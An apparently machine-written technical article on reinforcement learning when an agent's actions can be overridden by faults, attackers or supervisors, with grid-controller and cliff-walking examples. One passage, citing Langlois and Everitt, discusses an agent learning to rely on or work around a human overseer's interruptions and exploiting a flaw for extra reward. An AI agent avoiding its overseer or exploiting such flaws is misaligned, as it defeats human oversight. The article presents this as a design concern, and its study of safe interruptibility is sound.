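# Reinforcement learning when the agent's actions can be overridden

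## What it means for a controller to lose control

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to behave by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. In the standard theory, the action the agent chooses is always carried out. Work on loss of control studies cases where a fault, an attacker or a supervisor determines the action at some steps, and the agent has to take this into account when choosing its own actions.

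A controller in an electricity distribution grid might read the loads and voltages on its part of the network every few minutes and send a command, such as closing a switch or charging a battery. The equipment nearly always carries out the command, but sometimes a relay sticks, or an intruder on the communication channel substitutes another command, and the network responds to something the controller never chose. In December 2015, hackers broke into the systems of three Ukrainian distribution companies and switched off 30 substations, leaving about 230,000 people without electricity for one to six hours. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning robust policies when losing control* that newer "smart" grids need communication channels to manage energy across many devices, and that attackers can get in through those channels.

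The controller may be unable to prevent such events, but it can still decide how much room to leave for them, for instance by not running a power line so close to its limit that one wrong switching command would trip it. That margin reduces performance every day and helps only rarely, so it is hard to decide how large to make it. The decision matters most in critical domains, where a rare wrong action can do severe damage. *Reinforcement Learning for Critical Domains* (Bloembergen, Klima and colleagues) lists transport networks, security systems and power grids as systems that a local failure could destabilise as a whole.

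### States, actions, rewards and values

A *state* describes the situation at one moment. For the grid controller, it consists of the present loads, voltages and switch positions. An *action* is a command the agent can give. After each action, the environment returns a new state and a *reward*, which is a single number. For example, the reward might be minus the cost of the energy lost in that interval, with a large penalty for a blackout. A *policy*, π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and π(a | s) is the probability that the agent picks action a in state s.

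The agent tries to maximise the *return*, which adds up the rewards from now on. Long-running problems usually shrink distant rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a delay of ten steps cuts a reward's weight to about a third. Setting γ = 1 removes discounting, which works as long as every run ends.

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and the discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. In an ordinary MDP, the action a that enters P is always the one the policy picked, but when the controller loses control, a may be a different action.

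The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the expected return from executing action a in state s and then following a stated policy. It assumes that the action takes effect and does not measure how likely that is. An agent that knew the Q-values of the best possible policy could act optimally by picking the action with the highest Q-value in each state. A policy that chooses actions this way is *greedy* with respect to the Q-values.

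### Learning step by step beside a cliff

Cliff walking is the usual toy problem for this. The board has 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, the goal is in the bottom-right corner, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. The agent can move up, down, left or right. Each step brings a reward of −1, except that a step into the cliff brings −100 and returns the agent to the start. An *episode*, one complete run, ends only at the goal. Gymnasium, a standard software library of test problems, includes a version with these rewards called *Cliff Walking*. *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, 2019) also uses these rewards, without discounting.

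The shortest safe route goes up one cell, along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal. It takes 13 steps, for a return of −13. Walking one row further from the edge takes 15 steps, and walking along the top row takes 17.

An agent that starts without a map has to discover this by trial. In *temporal-difference learning* it keeps a table with an estimated Q-value for every state and action, and after each step it corrects one entry:

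Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, V(s′) is the current estimate of that state's value, and the learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. The quantity r + γ V(s′) is the *target*, and the bracketed term, the target minus the old estimate, is the temporal-difference error. The agent can update before the episode ends because it uses its estimate for the next state in place of the rest of the return.

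The agent also has to explore, or it would never find out about actions that look poor at first. The usual method is ε-greedy, in which the agent picks uniformly among all the actions with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest Q-value.

Three classic algorithms share the update rule and differ only in how they calculate V(s′). Suppose the agent has just stepped right along the cliff edge, the goal is now 8 steps away, and ε is 0.1. Say the table holds −8 for moving right from the new cell, −10 each for up and left, and −113 for down (100 for the fall and 13 for walking the whole route again).

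| Algorithm | Estimate used for the next state | Target in this example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | the highest Q-value there | −9 |
| Sarsa | the Q-value of the action the agent actually picks next | usually −9, but −114 one time in forty |
| Expected Sarsa | the average Q-value, weighted by the agent's own policy | about −11.7 |

Q-learning is *off-policy* because it learns the value of the greedy policy while a different, exploratory policy generates the experience. Sarsa is *on-policy* because it learns the value of the policy generating the experience, including its random moves. Expected Sarsa, used on-policy as here, estimates the same values as Sarsa, but each update averages over the possible next actions instead of using one sampled action, which removes much of the noise.

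With ε fixed at 0.1, Q-learning learns the 13-step route along the cliff edge and keeps falling off. In each of the ten cells above the cliff, the agent has a 1-in-40 chance of randomly stepping down, so it has roughly a 22% chance of falling per crossing. Sarsa learns a longer route further from the edge and collects more reward during training. If the agent gradually stops exploring, both methods end up on the short route.

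Q-learning calculates state values correctly under the assumption that every later action will be the best one, but this assumption is false for an agent that sometimes loses control. Sarsa learns more cautious values, which look closer to what the grid controller needs, but only because of randomness that occurs during training. Its values don't account for an intrusion that has never happened. This gap led Klima et al. to develop Q(κ), a variant of Q-learning that includes the assumed chance of losing control directly in the target.

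### Faults, attackers and supervisors

An *override* happens when something other than the agent determines which action takes effect. The *chosen action* is the one the agent's policy selects, and the *executed action* is the one the environment responds to. Without an override, the two are the same.

A controller can lose control through a fault, which no one intends. Klima and colleagues list an earthquake and a malfunctioning node among the reasons a controller might run a policy other than the desired one. Researchers often represent a fault as an action picked uniformly at random. This is convenient, but it is a poor description of a switch that has jammed shut, which fails in the same direction every time.

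Attackers replace the agent's actions to serve their own goals. In the worst case, their goal is to minimize the agent's return.

A human overseer overrides an agent's actions to help. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) considers an overseer who interrupts an agent because nobody can specify in advance which states are unsafe, such as someone who keeps an autonomous car from leaving the road during training. If the overseer will be absent after training, the car should not learn to rely on being rescued. Developers also don't want it to learn how to avoid the overseer. Few would object to an agent that learns to work around a broken relay, but an agent that learns to work around its overseer defeats the purpose of oversight. The two cases can be mathematically identical, so the difference must come from what the designers want.

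Loss of control has no sharp boundary. Langlois and Everitt's framework also covers an agent that damages its own actuators, and errors introduced when engineers compress a policy to fit on small hardware.

In the slippery version of the cliff task, described in EnvPool's *toy text* documentation, the executed action matches the chosen one only a third of the time. Otherwise, the agent moves in one of the two perpendicular directions, with equal probability.

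Klima and colleagues deliberately treat the transition probabilities P as part of the environment and the expected probability of an override as part of the agent's internal model. Folding the slipping into P works well if the slip is always present. Keeping the two separate lets an agent learn how the grid responds to commands during ordinary operation, then combine that knowledge with an assumption about attacks it has never seen. If the assumption changes, the agent has to recalculate its policy, but what it learned about the grid remains valid.

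### Best response

The *best response* to a fixed override rule is the agent's policy with the highest expected return. This return counts the rewards of the executed actions, not what the chosen actions would have earned if none had been overridden. Langlois and Everitt also define an optimal policy by the return when the environment receives the modified actions.

In the simplest case an override happens at each step with a fixed probability κ, independently of what went before, and an *override policy* σ then picks the action. The environment experiences a mixture, the *executed policy*:

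(1 − κ) π(a | s) + κ σ(a | s)

The agent can change only π in this expression. The same definition of best response applies when the override probability depends on the state or when control stays lost for several steps, though those models need more mathematical structure.

A best response can look strange to someone who forgets about the overrides. In the start cell on the slippery board, choosing left, straight into the wall, is far better than the obvious choice of up, although it would waste a step on an ordinary board. An agent that chooses left may move left or down, which both leave it where it is, or up, which is where it wants to go. If it keeps choosing left, its total penalty before it gets out of that corner averages 3. An agent that chooses up may instead move left or right, and right is the cliff. If it keeps choosing up, its total penalty averages 102.

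Best response is therefore a different aim from both optimal play in the undisturbed MDP and preparing for the worst at every step. An agent that assumed an attacker was always in control would have no reason to prefer one policy to another, since none of its choices would take effect. When κ is zero, the best response is the ordinary optimal policy, and as κ grows, it moves away from that policy as far as the expected damage justifies.

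### An attacker who knows the policy

To specify σ for attackers, Klima and his co-authors borrow an assumption from *Stackelberg games*, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before replying. Security researchers use these games to plan patrols, and Klima and his co-authors mention deployed systems for airport security and US Coast Guard scheduling. These systems assume that an attacker watches the guards for a while and then strikes where it will do damage. For a learning controller, the assumption is that the attacker knows the agent's policy and reacts to it. When the attacker gets control, it executes the action with the lowest Q-value, which at the edge of the cliff means stepping down.

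This is consistent with holding the override rule fixed. The rule is always "execute whichever action is worst for this agent", but the action it selects may change whenever the agent changes its policy.

Assuming a fully informed attacker is practical because the agent's Q-table already contains the attacker's choice, so there is no second set of values to learn. The assumption is also cautious, because if overrides arrive at random with probability κ, a less informed attacker can do no more harm, and the return calculated for the informed attacker is a floor. The floor holds only if the timing of overrides is random. An intruder who waits until a line is already near its limit can do more harm than a model with the same κ everywhere allows for.

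If the overrides are actually random faults, planning for an informed attacker makes the agent take too long a detour. At the cliff's edge, a uniformly random override pushes the agent down only a quarter of the time, whereas the attacker does so every time, so the immediate danger is a quarter of what the agent plans for.

### Where the problem came from

The problem in this form goes back to Richard Klima and Karl Tuyls, then at the University of Liverpool, and Daan Bloembergen and Michael Kaisers at Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica in Amsterdam. They presented *Learning robust policies when losing control* at a workshop on adaptive and learning agents in 2018. *Towards learning to best respond when losing control* (Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, 2018), presented that October at the European Workshop on Reinforcement Learning in Lille, introduced the "best respond" wording and added agents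 that cannot communicate with one another. The May 2019 conference paper added convergence proofs and single-agent tests on the cliff. Smart Grids Plus, a European research programme, partly funded the work.

The 2019 paper acknowledges earlier work on the idea. Chris Gaskett's β-pessimistic Q-learning, published in 2003, is comparable to Q(κ). In Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya's 2005 work on robust reinforcement learning, an agent and a disturber act at the same time. Klima and colleagues instead put one controller in charge at a time, switch between controllers at random, and let each have any objective, so one model covers both a jammed switch and an enemy.

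The experiments in the three papers use small boards of cells with a cliff or puddles to avoid. Despite the discussion of power grids, none of the experiments involves a real or simulated one.

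## Writing down who chooses the action, when, and to what end

Before a designer can calculate a best response for a grid controller, they have to write down how the controller loses control: who else might choose the action, when control passes to them, what they want, what triggers an override, and what the agent can observe.

### Who might have control

Klima and colleagues start from a list C = {σ₁, …, σₘ} of all the policies that might determine an action, including the agent's own policy π. For a grid controller, the list might also contain a jammed switch, which produces the same command in every state, and an intruder. Each policy σ has a probability p(σ | s) of being in control in state s, and these probabilities add up to 1. The executed policy is then the weighted mixture

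Σ_σ p(σ | s) σ(a | s)

Suppose the agent has control with probability 0.97, the jammed switch with probability 0.02 and the intruder with probability 0.01. The agent would leave a backup line disconnected, while the jammed switch and the intruder would both connect it. So the line is connected with probability 0.03, and the network responds the same way regardless of which one connected it.

If there is only one override policy and the override probability is the same in every state, the sum reduces to the mixture (1 − κ)π + κσ. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) use this mixture in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, but always take σ to be the policy that minimises the agent's return. They call the result a *probabilistic action-robust MDP* and compare an override to a sudden push on a robot. In their second model, which represents a constant disturbing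 force, an adversary adds noise to every action. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) reviews both models as existing defences against attacks on actions.

Listing the possible override policies also helps with an older problem, which is how a designer should choose the set of possible transition probabilities in a *robust MDP*. The agent prepares for the worst member of this set, but Tessler and colleagues object that it isn't clear where the set should come from. Overrides provide one, because each possible override policy, mixed in with probability κ, produces one possible environment. A designer who knows what an intruder can command therefore doesn't have to guess how the physics of the network might vary.

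If a system has several controllers, the list must also specify which of them can fail together. In the puddle experiments by Klima and colleagues, one agent controls a robot's vertical movement and another controls its horizontal movement. Each loses control with probability κ/2, but never at the same time as the other, so an attacker can change only one agent's part of the move. It would be risky to assume that grid controllers sharing a communication channel never fail together. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers both the case where every agent misbehaves with a small probability and the case where a single agent misbehaves often.

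### When control passes

A constant κ is the easiest assumption to work with because it is a single number that experts can debate and the designer can vary. Klima and colleagues use a constant κ in all their experiments. However, it can't represent an intruder who waits for a vulnerable moment. Klima and colleagues suggest letting the probability depend on the state or the time, since some states are more critical than others. The notation p(σ | s) already allows this, as long as the state includes the time.

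Supervisors may also want to vary the probability over time. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a scheme by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong that limits how often interruptions take effect early on, so that the agent can still learn. The limit then loosens, and in the long run the agent always responds to an interruption.

Neither a constant κ nor a state-dependent one captures an attacker who tends to keep control after taking it. Suppose an attacker takes control with probability 0.01 per step and then loses it with probability 0.2 per step. Each takeover lasts five steps on average, and the agent is out of control about 4.8% of the time. A constant κ of 0.048 gives the same share of overridden steps but spreads them out. If the agent on the cliff board walks one row back from the edge, the attacker needs two consecutive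 downward steps to push it off. At a typical step, the chance that the attacker controls both this step and the next is about 0.2% under the constant model and 3.8% under the persistent one, so an agent that planned with the constant model would walk too close to the edge.

The first paper by Klima and colleagues allows control to persist by making the next controller depend on the present one, p(σ′ | σ). Their October 2018 paper has a more general *control transition function*, C(s, a, c) → c′, where c has control now and c′ has it next. But the algorithms they test in both papers use probabilities that don't depend on who had control before.

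The standard way to represent persistence is to add a state variable that records who has control. *FlipDyn* (2022), a model of two players competing to control a physical system, has a variable that is 0 when the defender has control and 1 when the adversary does. Whoever has control keeps it until the other player makes an unopposed takeover move. If both move at once, the moves cancel out. *FlipDyn with Control* (2023) keeps this variable and also works out how each player should steer the system while in control. In these games the players decide when to attempt a takeover, whereas in Klima's model the timing is random.

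If the state includes a variable for who has control, losing control is an ordinary transition, and standard reinforcement learning applies. Klima and colleagues reject this option and instead build the probabilities of who has control into the update rule, so that the agent values the next state by averaging over who might control it. One reason they give is that the extra variable doubles the number of states. Their update also keeps the designer's assumption about overrides separate from the environment, so the agent can prepare for attacks it has never seen. An agent that learned only from experience would learn nothing about the states in which an attacker has control until an attacker took control.

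In their 2018 papers, Klima and colleagues address the objection that loss of control is simply a new *Markov game*, an MDP with more than one player, which existing methods can already handle. They answer that the attacker chooses from the same actions as the agent, so the agent already has a Q-value for every command the attacker could give. A general-purpose method would not take advantage of this.

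These reasons are convincing when each step's controller is drawn independently, because the previous controller then doesn't help predict what comes next, and averaging loses no information. When control persists, the value of a state depends on who holds control, so the calculation must include the control variable. The designer can still supply the probabilities without waiting for the agent to experience an attack.

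### What the override policy is trying to do

Klima's model can represent an attacker who minimises the agent's return, a fault that picks actions at random, or a controller with some other aim. The agent's own Q-table is enough to model the attacker and the random fault.

The *Empirical Study* distinguishes two kinds of worst-case override. In the first, a greedy attacker picks the action that looks worst at the current step. If no Q-function is available, it picks the action the agent's policy is least likely to choose. This is a weak substitute because the policy may give a probability near zero both to an action that wastes a little energy and to one that causes a blackout. In the second, the attacker is another agent, trained by reinforcement learning to reduce the original agent's return. It can choose an action that does little harm now in order to do more harm later.

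Some intruders don't care about the agent's return. For example, a dishonest energy trader might break into the controller to keep a battery full and sell the power when the price rises. The trader neither wants a blackout nor tries to prevent one. To predict the trader's commands, the agent needs a second Q-function, based on the trader's rewards. The general model of Klima and colleagues therefore has a separate Q-function for each policy that might take control, and the agent learns all of them from the experience its own behaviour generates.

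The difficulty is that the agent's experience reflects its own habits. Suppose it charges the battery 10% of the time in some state, while the trader would charge it 80% of the time. An average over the agent's experience gives charging far too little weight. *Importance sampling* corrects this by multiplying each experience by the ratio

σ(a | s) / π(a | s)

Charging gets a weight of 0.8/0.1 = 8, and not charging gets 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. If charging earns the trader 10 and not charging earns nothing, the unweighted average over the agent's experience is 1. With the weights, the average is 0.1 × 8 × 10 = 8, which is what the trader would earn on average.

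Klima and colleagues multiply the learning step for the second Q-function by this ratio:

Q^σ(s, a) ← Q^σ(s, a) + α [σ(a | s) / π(a | s)] [target − Q^σ(s, a)]

In this one-step form, the ratio changes how quickly an entry moves but not where it settles, because the entry already belongs to a particular action. The ratio can also be very large. If an intruder always picks an action that the agent takes one time in forty, the ratio is 40. With a learning rate of 0.1, the entry moves by four times the error and overshoots. If the agent never takes the action, there is no experience to reweight.

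As written, the update also uses the agent's own reward for every controller, and the agent values the next state as the probability-weighted sum of the controllers' value functions. This makes sense only if all the values measure the same thing. For the trader, the designer would have to learn Q^σ from the trader's rewards and use it only to predict what the trader will do. The agent's own Q-values should then measure how much that action harms the agent. No experiment in the 2018 and 2019 papers tests an override policy with a separate aim.

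### What triggers an override

In the model so far, overrides occur by chance, even if the chance depends on the state. A *shield* is a safety mechanism that steps in because of the action the agent has chosen. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, name energy grids among the applications where such guarantees matter. They define a safety check φ(s, a) that equals 1 if someone can verify in advance that the action is safe, and 0 otherwise. The rule is

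executed action = a if φ(s, a) = 1, and ψ(s) otherwise

The replacement ψ(s) may be a randomly chosen verified action or a failsafe controller's command. The check never passes an unsafe action, but it may reject a safe one that it can't verify. Another design, called *projection*, replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one.

An override of this kind can happen without a supervisor. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) includes limited power range among the reasons an executed action can differ from the chosen one. If a controller sets a charging rate above a battery's maximum, the battery charges at its maximum rate.

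*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) defines a shield more generally, as a function that takes the history so far and the agent's probabilities for its next action, and returns new probabilities. Such a shield doesn't depend on what the agent would do in other situations.

A supervisor might want to decide whether to intervene in one state based on what the policy would do in another. In an example by Langlois and Everitt, an agent can perform a task either in a simulation or in reality, and both versions contain a flaw that it can exploit for extra reward. When the agent enters the real version, the supervisor first runs the agent's policy in the simulation and aborts the real task if the policy exploits the flaw there. A supervisor could also inspect the internal activations of the agent's neural network and let the agent proceed only if they look acceptable.

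To cover all these cases, Langlois and Everitt define a *modified-action MDP*. It consists of an ordinary MDP and one additional function:

P_A(a | π, s)

This is the probability that action a takes effect in state s when the agent's policy is π. The function may use the whole policy, including what it would do in other states. The earlier cases correspond to particular choices of P_A:

- In an ordinary MDP, P_A(a | π, s) = π(a | s).
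- For overrides that occur by chance, P_A(a | π, s) = Σ_σ p(σ | s) σ(a | s), with π as one of the policies in the sum. If an attacker knows the agent's policy, σ itself depends on π, which the definition allows.
- For a shield that replaces actions, P_A(a | π, s) = φ(s, a) π(a | s) + u ψ(a | s). Here u is the total probability that π gives to unverified actions, and ψ(a | s) is the probability that the replacement is a.

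In one example state, connecting the backup line would be unsafe. The agent holds with probability 0.6, charges the battery with probability 0.3 and connects the line with probability 0.1.

| Override rule | Hold | Charge | Connect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Random command, κ = 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Worst command, κ = 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Shield that replaces unsafe commands with "hold" | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
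| Shield that rescales the safe probabilities | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

P_A can depend on history only through the current state. The definition therefore covers a persistent loss of control if the state records who has control, and a shield that uses the history if the state includes the relevant part of that history.

This generality makes the best policy harder to find. If overrides happen by chance, the agent can use the Q-values in each state to find its best action there. But when the override depends on the whole policy, changing an action in the simulation can change what happens in reality, so the agent can't improve its policy one state at a time. Common learning algorithms also differ in whether they adapt to such overrides.

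### What the agent observes

After each step, the agent may know the action it chose, the action that took effect, or both. This determines which entry in its Q-table it updates. Suppose the agent chooses to hold, an intruder connects the line, and a blackout follows. An agent that sees only its own choice lowers its estimate for "hold", while one that sees the executed action lowers its estimate for "connect", which caused the blackout. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that the part of a shielded agent that estimates values learn from the executed action.

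Learning from the chosen action is not always a mistake. It treats the override as part of the environment, and the resulting Q-value measures what it is worth to *choose* an action instead of what it is worth to execute it. For overrides that occur with probability κ, whatever the agent chooses, the two are related by

Q_chosen(s, a) = (1 − κ) Q(s, a) + κ Σ_b σ(b | s) Q(s, b)

The last term is the same for every a, so both kinds of Q-value rank the actions in the same order. The two rankings can differ when the override depends on the chosen action, as on the slippery cliff board, where moving up from the start is good to execute but dangerous to choose.

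Langlois and Everitt note that a designer can treat an override as part of the environment only if the override depends on nothing about the policy except what it does in the current state. The supervisor who runs simulations doesn't meet this condition, because the same choice in the same state may lead to different results depending on the rest of the policy.

For shields that use projection, the designer can treat the shield as part of the agent's policy instead of the environment. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, prove that under mild assumptions the optimal values are the same either way. Learning can still be hard, because many unsafe actions lead to the same safe one and earn the same return. An agent that asks for far too much power gets no sign that asking for slightly too much would be closer to acceptable. When the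 shield is part of the environment, researchers commonly subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the size of the correction.

An agent that sees both the action it chose and the action that was executed can detect overrides and estimate how often they happen. Counting mismatches underestimates the override rate, because an override sometimes picks the same action the agent chose. If overrides pick uniformly at random among four actions, a quarter of them go unnoticed on average, so the agent should multiply the mismatch rate by 4/3.

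An attacker may also falsify the agent's observations. *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) cites research on attackers who take over a plant while hiding from its supervisory system, including attacks on load frequency control, which keeps a power grid's frequency steady as demand changes. The controller's observations would then indicate that its own commands had taken effect.

### A grid controller with all five decisions made

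Suppose a controller acts every five minutes and can do nothing, charge a battery, discharge it or connect a backup line. The state consists of the loads, voltages, battery level, switch positions and time of day. A protective relay always blocks the line from connecting above a certain load. Since the relay is a permanent part of the network, the designer includes its effect in the transition probabilities P and uses the override model only for an intruder.

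| Decision | Choice for this controller |
| --- | --- |
| Who might have control | The controller's policy π or an intruder's policy σ |
| When control passes | The intruder gets in with probability 0.0001 per step during the four-hour evening peak and 0.00001 otherwise, then loses control with probability 0.25 per step |
| What the intruder wants | To minimise the controller's return |
| What triggers the override | Chance, given the time of day |
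| What the controller observes | Its own command and, from separate meters, what the equipment did |

These probabilities are invented, but the designer can check whether they are reasonable by converting them into intrusions per year. With 48 steps a day in the peak and 240 outside it, there would be between two and three intrusions a year, each lasting 20 minutes on average. Someone who knows the utility's security record can judge that figure much more easily than a probability of 0.00001.

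Because the intruder stays for several steps, the state needs a variable c for who has control. As a modified-action MDP, the model is

P_A(a | π, (s, c)) = π(a | s) if c is the controller, and σ(a | s) if c is the intruder

The controller doesn't need the value of c before it chooses a command. If it has lost control, its choice makes no difference, so it can always choose as though it were in control. Afterwards, it needs to identify which command took effect so that it updates the right Q-value. If the intruder could also falsify the meters, the controller would attribute the damage to its own commands, and the designer would have to change the last row of the table.

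## Calculating the best response when the override is known

A designer who knows the transition probabilities P, the rewards R and the override rule can calculate the best response without trial and error. The calculation is the usual one for an MDP, with one change to allow for the chance that something else picks the next action. In the simplest adversarial case, κ is constant and the attacker knows the agent's policy.

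### The value of a state that someone else may control

It is easiest to work backwards from the end of an episode. With one step left, Q(s, a) is just the reward R(s, a), and the expected reward in state s is

(1 − κ) Σ_a π(a | s) Q(s, a) + κ Σ_b σ(b | s) Q(s, b)

The agent controls only the first sum, and makes it as large as possible by always choosing the action with the highest Q-value. The attacker controls only the second sum, and makes it as small as possible by always picking the action with the lowest. The state is therefore worth

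V(s) = (1 − κ) max_a Q(s, a) + κ min_a Q(s, a)

One step earlier, an action earns its reward and leads to a state whose value is now available:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Together, these two equations form the *robust Bellman equation* for overrides. A *Bellman equation* expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that may follow it. Applying the two equations repeatedly takes the calculation back to the start of the episode.

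In *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove that this procedure finds the best worst-case return for episodes of fixed length. The delicate step is showing that the attacker can do its worst in every later state at once, which holds because its choice in one state doesn't limit its choice in any other.

At the cliff edge, the example table has −8 for moving right, −10 each for up and left, and −113 for down. Q-learning values that cell at −8. With κ = 0.1, the new rule gives 0.9 × (−8) + 0.1 × (−113) = −18.5.

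Replacing the maximum in the first equation with an average over an existing controller's policy gives that controller's value against the attacker. If overrides follow a fixed rule σ instead of a worst-case one, the average Σ_b σ(b | s) Q(s, b) replaces the minimum. With uniformly random faults, the cliff-edge cell is worth about −10.7.

Expected Sarsa gives that cell the same value when ε = 0.1, because an exploring agent in effect overrides itself at random. *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* (2018) looks for the best policy for an agent that hands control to a fixed policy with a given probability. If the fixed policy is uniformly random, the resulting policy is both the best policy for an ε-greedy agent and the best response to random faults.

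### Why repeated sweeps find the answer

A controller that runs indefinitely has no last step to start from. The designer can instead start with any guess at the Q-values, apply both equations to every state and action, and repeat. This is *value iteration*, and it works whenever γ is below 1.

To see why, take two tables of Q-values that differ by at most d in any entry. The highest values in a given state can't differ by more than d, since the best action in one table is worth at most d less in the other. The same goes for the lowest values. The two versions of V(s) therefore differ by at most

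(1 − κ) d + κ d = d

The next equation averages V over the possible next states, which can't widen the gap, and multiplies the average by γ, so after one sweep the tables differ by at most γd. An update with this property is a *contraction*. It can have only one solution, because two different solutions would have to move closer together in a sweep that leaves both unchanged. Repeated sweeps bring any starting guess toward that solution. With γ = 0.9, an initial error of 100 falls below 1 within 44 sweeps, whatever the value of κ.

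Klima and colleagues prove this with Szepesvári and Littman's general theory of MDPs, in which operations other than the maximum can determine a state's value. They cite a theorem that any linear combination of operations that don't widen gaps also doesn't widen them. Their wording is too broad, since doubling the maximum would double the gap. Their conclusion still holds because the weights 1 − κ and κ add up to 1.

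When γ = 1, the argument shows only that errors don't grow. The cliff and puddle experiments of Klima and colleagues use γ = 1, so this proof doesn't cover them. Undiscounted problems need a separate condition, usually that play eventually ends. Tessler and colleagues adapt an analysis of shortest-path games that relies on such a condition, and note that discounting satisfies it automatically.

### Why the agent needs neither randomness nor secrecy

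In many two-player games, a predictable player loses. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins match. A player who always shows heads loses to any opponent who notices, so the best strategy is to choose at random.

Overrides are different because only one action takes effect. Tessler and colleagues write the problem as a game in which the agent picks a, the attacker picks b, and the expected reward is

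(1 − κ) R(s, a) + κ R(s, b)

The transition probabilities combine in the same way. The best a doesn't depend on b, so the agent doesn't need to hide its choice by randomizing, and some deterministic policy is always a best response. This wouldn't hold if the attacker added noise to the agent's action, because the outcome would then depend on both choices together.

The order in which the two sides commit doesn't matter either. Suppose that executing "hold" in some state is worth −2, executing "connect" is worth −12, and κ = 0.1. The expected values are:

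| Agent's choice | Attacker picks hold | Attacker picks connect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold | −2 | −3 |
| Connect | −11 | −12 |

If the agent has to commit first, it chooses "hold", the attacker replies with "connect", and the value is −3. If the attacker has to commit first, it picks "connect", the agent replies with "hold", and the value is again −3. In general, for any functions f and g,

max_a min_b [f(a) + g(b)] = max_a f(a) + min_b g(b) = min_b max_a [f(a) + g(b)]

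In matching pennies, where a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth −1, a player gets −1 by choosing first and 1 by choosing second, after seeing the opponent's choice, if neither player can randomise.

Since the two orders give the same value in every state at every sweep, they also give the same final values. Tessler and colleagues prove this equality for discounted problems that go on forever, and Liu and colleagues prove it for episodes of fixed length.

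This means that, in this model, a grid operator gains no protection by keeping the controller's policy secret. An intruder who had to commit to its commands in advance, without seeing the policy, could do as much harm as one who had studied it. Assuming a fully informed attacker is therefore less pessimistic than it sounds, but only if overrides arrive at random times.

### Adapting by entering different states

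An override that doesn't depend on the chosen action adds the same amount, κ min_b Q(s, b), to the expected return of every choice, so the agent can ignore it in the current state and choose the action with the highest Q-value. The override still lowers the value of that state, and therefore the Q-values of the actions that lead there, so the agent adapts by changing which states it enters.

So a controller has to avoid loading a power line close to its limit or, if it can't, choose commands that soon bring the load down. Once the line is near its limit, choosing more cautious commands can't protect it immediately.

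The result also holds if κ varies from state to state, though the agent then has a further reason to avoid states where overrides are likely. The result fails if κ depends on the chosen action. Suppose a remote command, sent over a public network, has a Q-value of −5 but gives an intruder a 2% chance of substituting a command worth −100. A local command has a Q-value of −6 and no such risk. The remote command is worth 0.98 × (−5) + 0.02 × (−100) = −6.9, so the local one is better despite its lower Q-value.

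### A short route and a detour

The agent chooses between two routes to a goal, and rewards are not discounted. The short route is a ledge that takes 3 moves, each with a reward of −1. An override before any of these moves makes the agent fall, which gives a reward of −100 and ends the run. The detour takes 6 moves, also with a reward of −1 each, and an override there only wastes a step, which adds another −1. The agent cannot be overridden while choosing the route.

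Let L_n be the value of having n moves left on the ledge, with L₀ = 0. Before each move, the agent falls with probability κ and otherwise pays 1 and moves on:

L_n = (1 − κ)(−1 + L_{n−1}) − 100κ

With κ = 0.01, the values are −1.99 with one move left, −3.96 with two and −5.91 with three. The term −100κ doesn't depend on what the agent chooses on the ledge, so the agent can avoid it only by taking the other route.

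On the detour, an override costs a step and leaves the agent where it was:

D_n = (1 − κ)(−1 + D_{n−1}) + κ(−1 + D_n)

Solving for D_n gives D_n = D_{n−1} − 1/(1 − κ). Each move takes 1/(1 − κ) steps on average, and the whole detour has a value of −6/(1 − κ).

| κ | Short route | Detour | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −3.00 | −6.00 | Short route |
| 0.01 | −5.91 | −6.06 | Short route |
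| 0.1 | −29.54 | −6.67 | Detour |
| 0.5 | −88.38 | −12.00 | Detour |
| 0.95 | −100.04 | −120.00 | Short route |

The preference switches to the detour near κ = 0.0105, which is close to a rough estimate. Three chances of a fall lower the expected return by about 300κ, and the detour's three extra steps lower it by 3, so the two reductions are equal at κ ≈ 0.01.

Above κ ≈ 0.94, the agent switches back to the short route along the ledge because falling soon brings a smaller penalty than continuing on the detour. At these values of κ, the agent is out of control nearly all the time, and each move on the detour takes more than 16 steps on average. The total penalty for the detour grows without limit as κ approaches 1, whereas the penalty for the short route stays near 100 because a fall ends the run.

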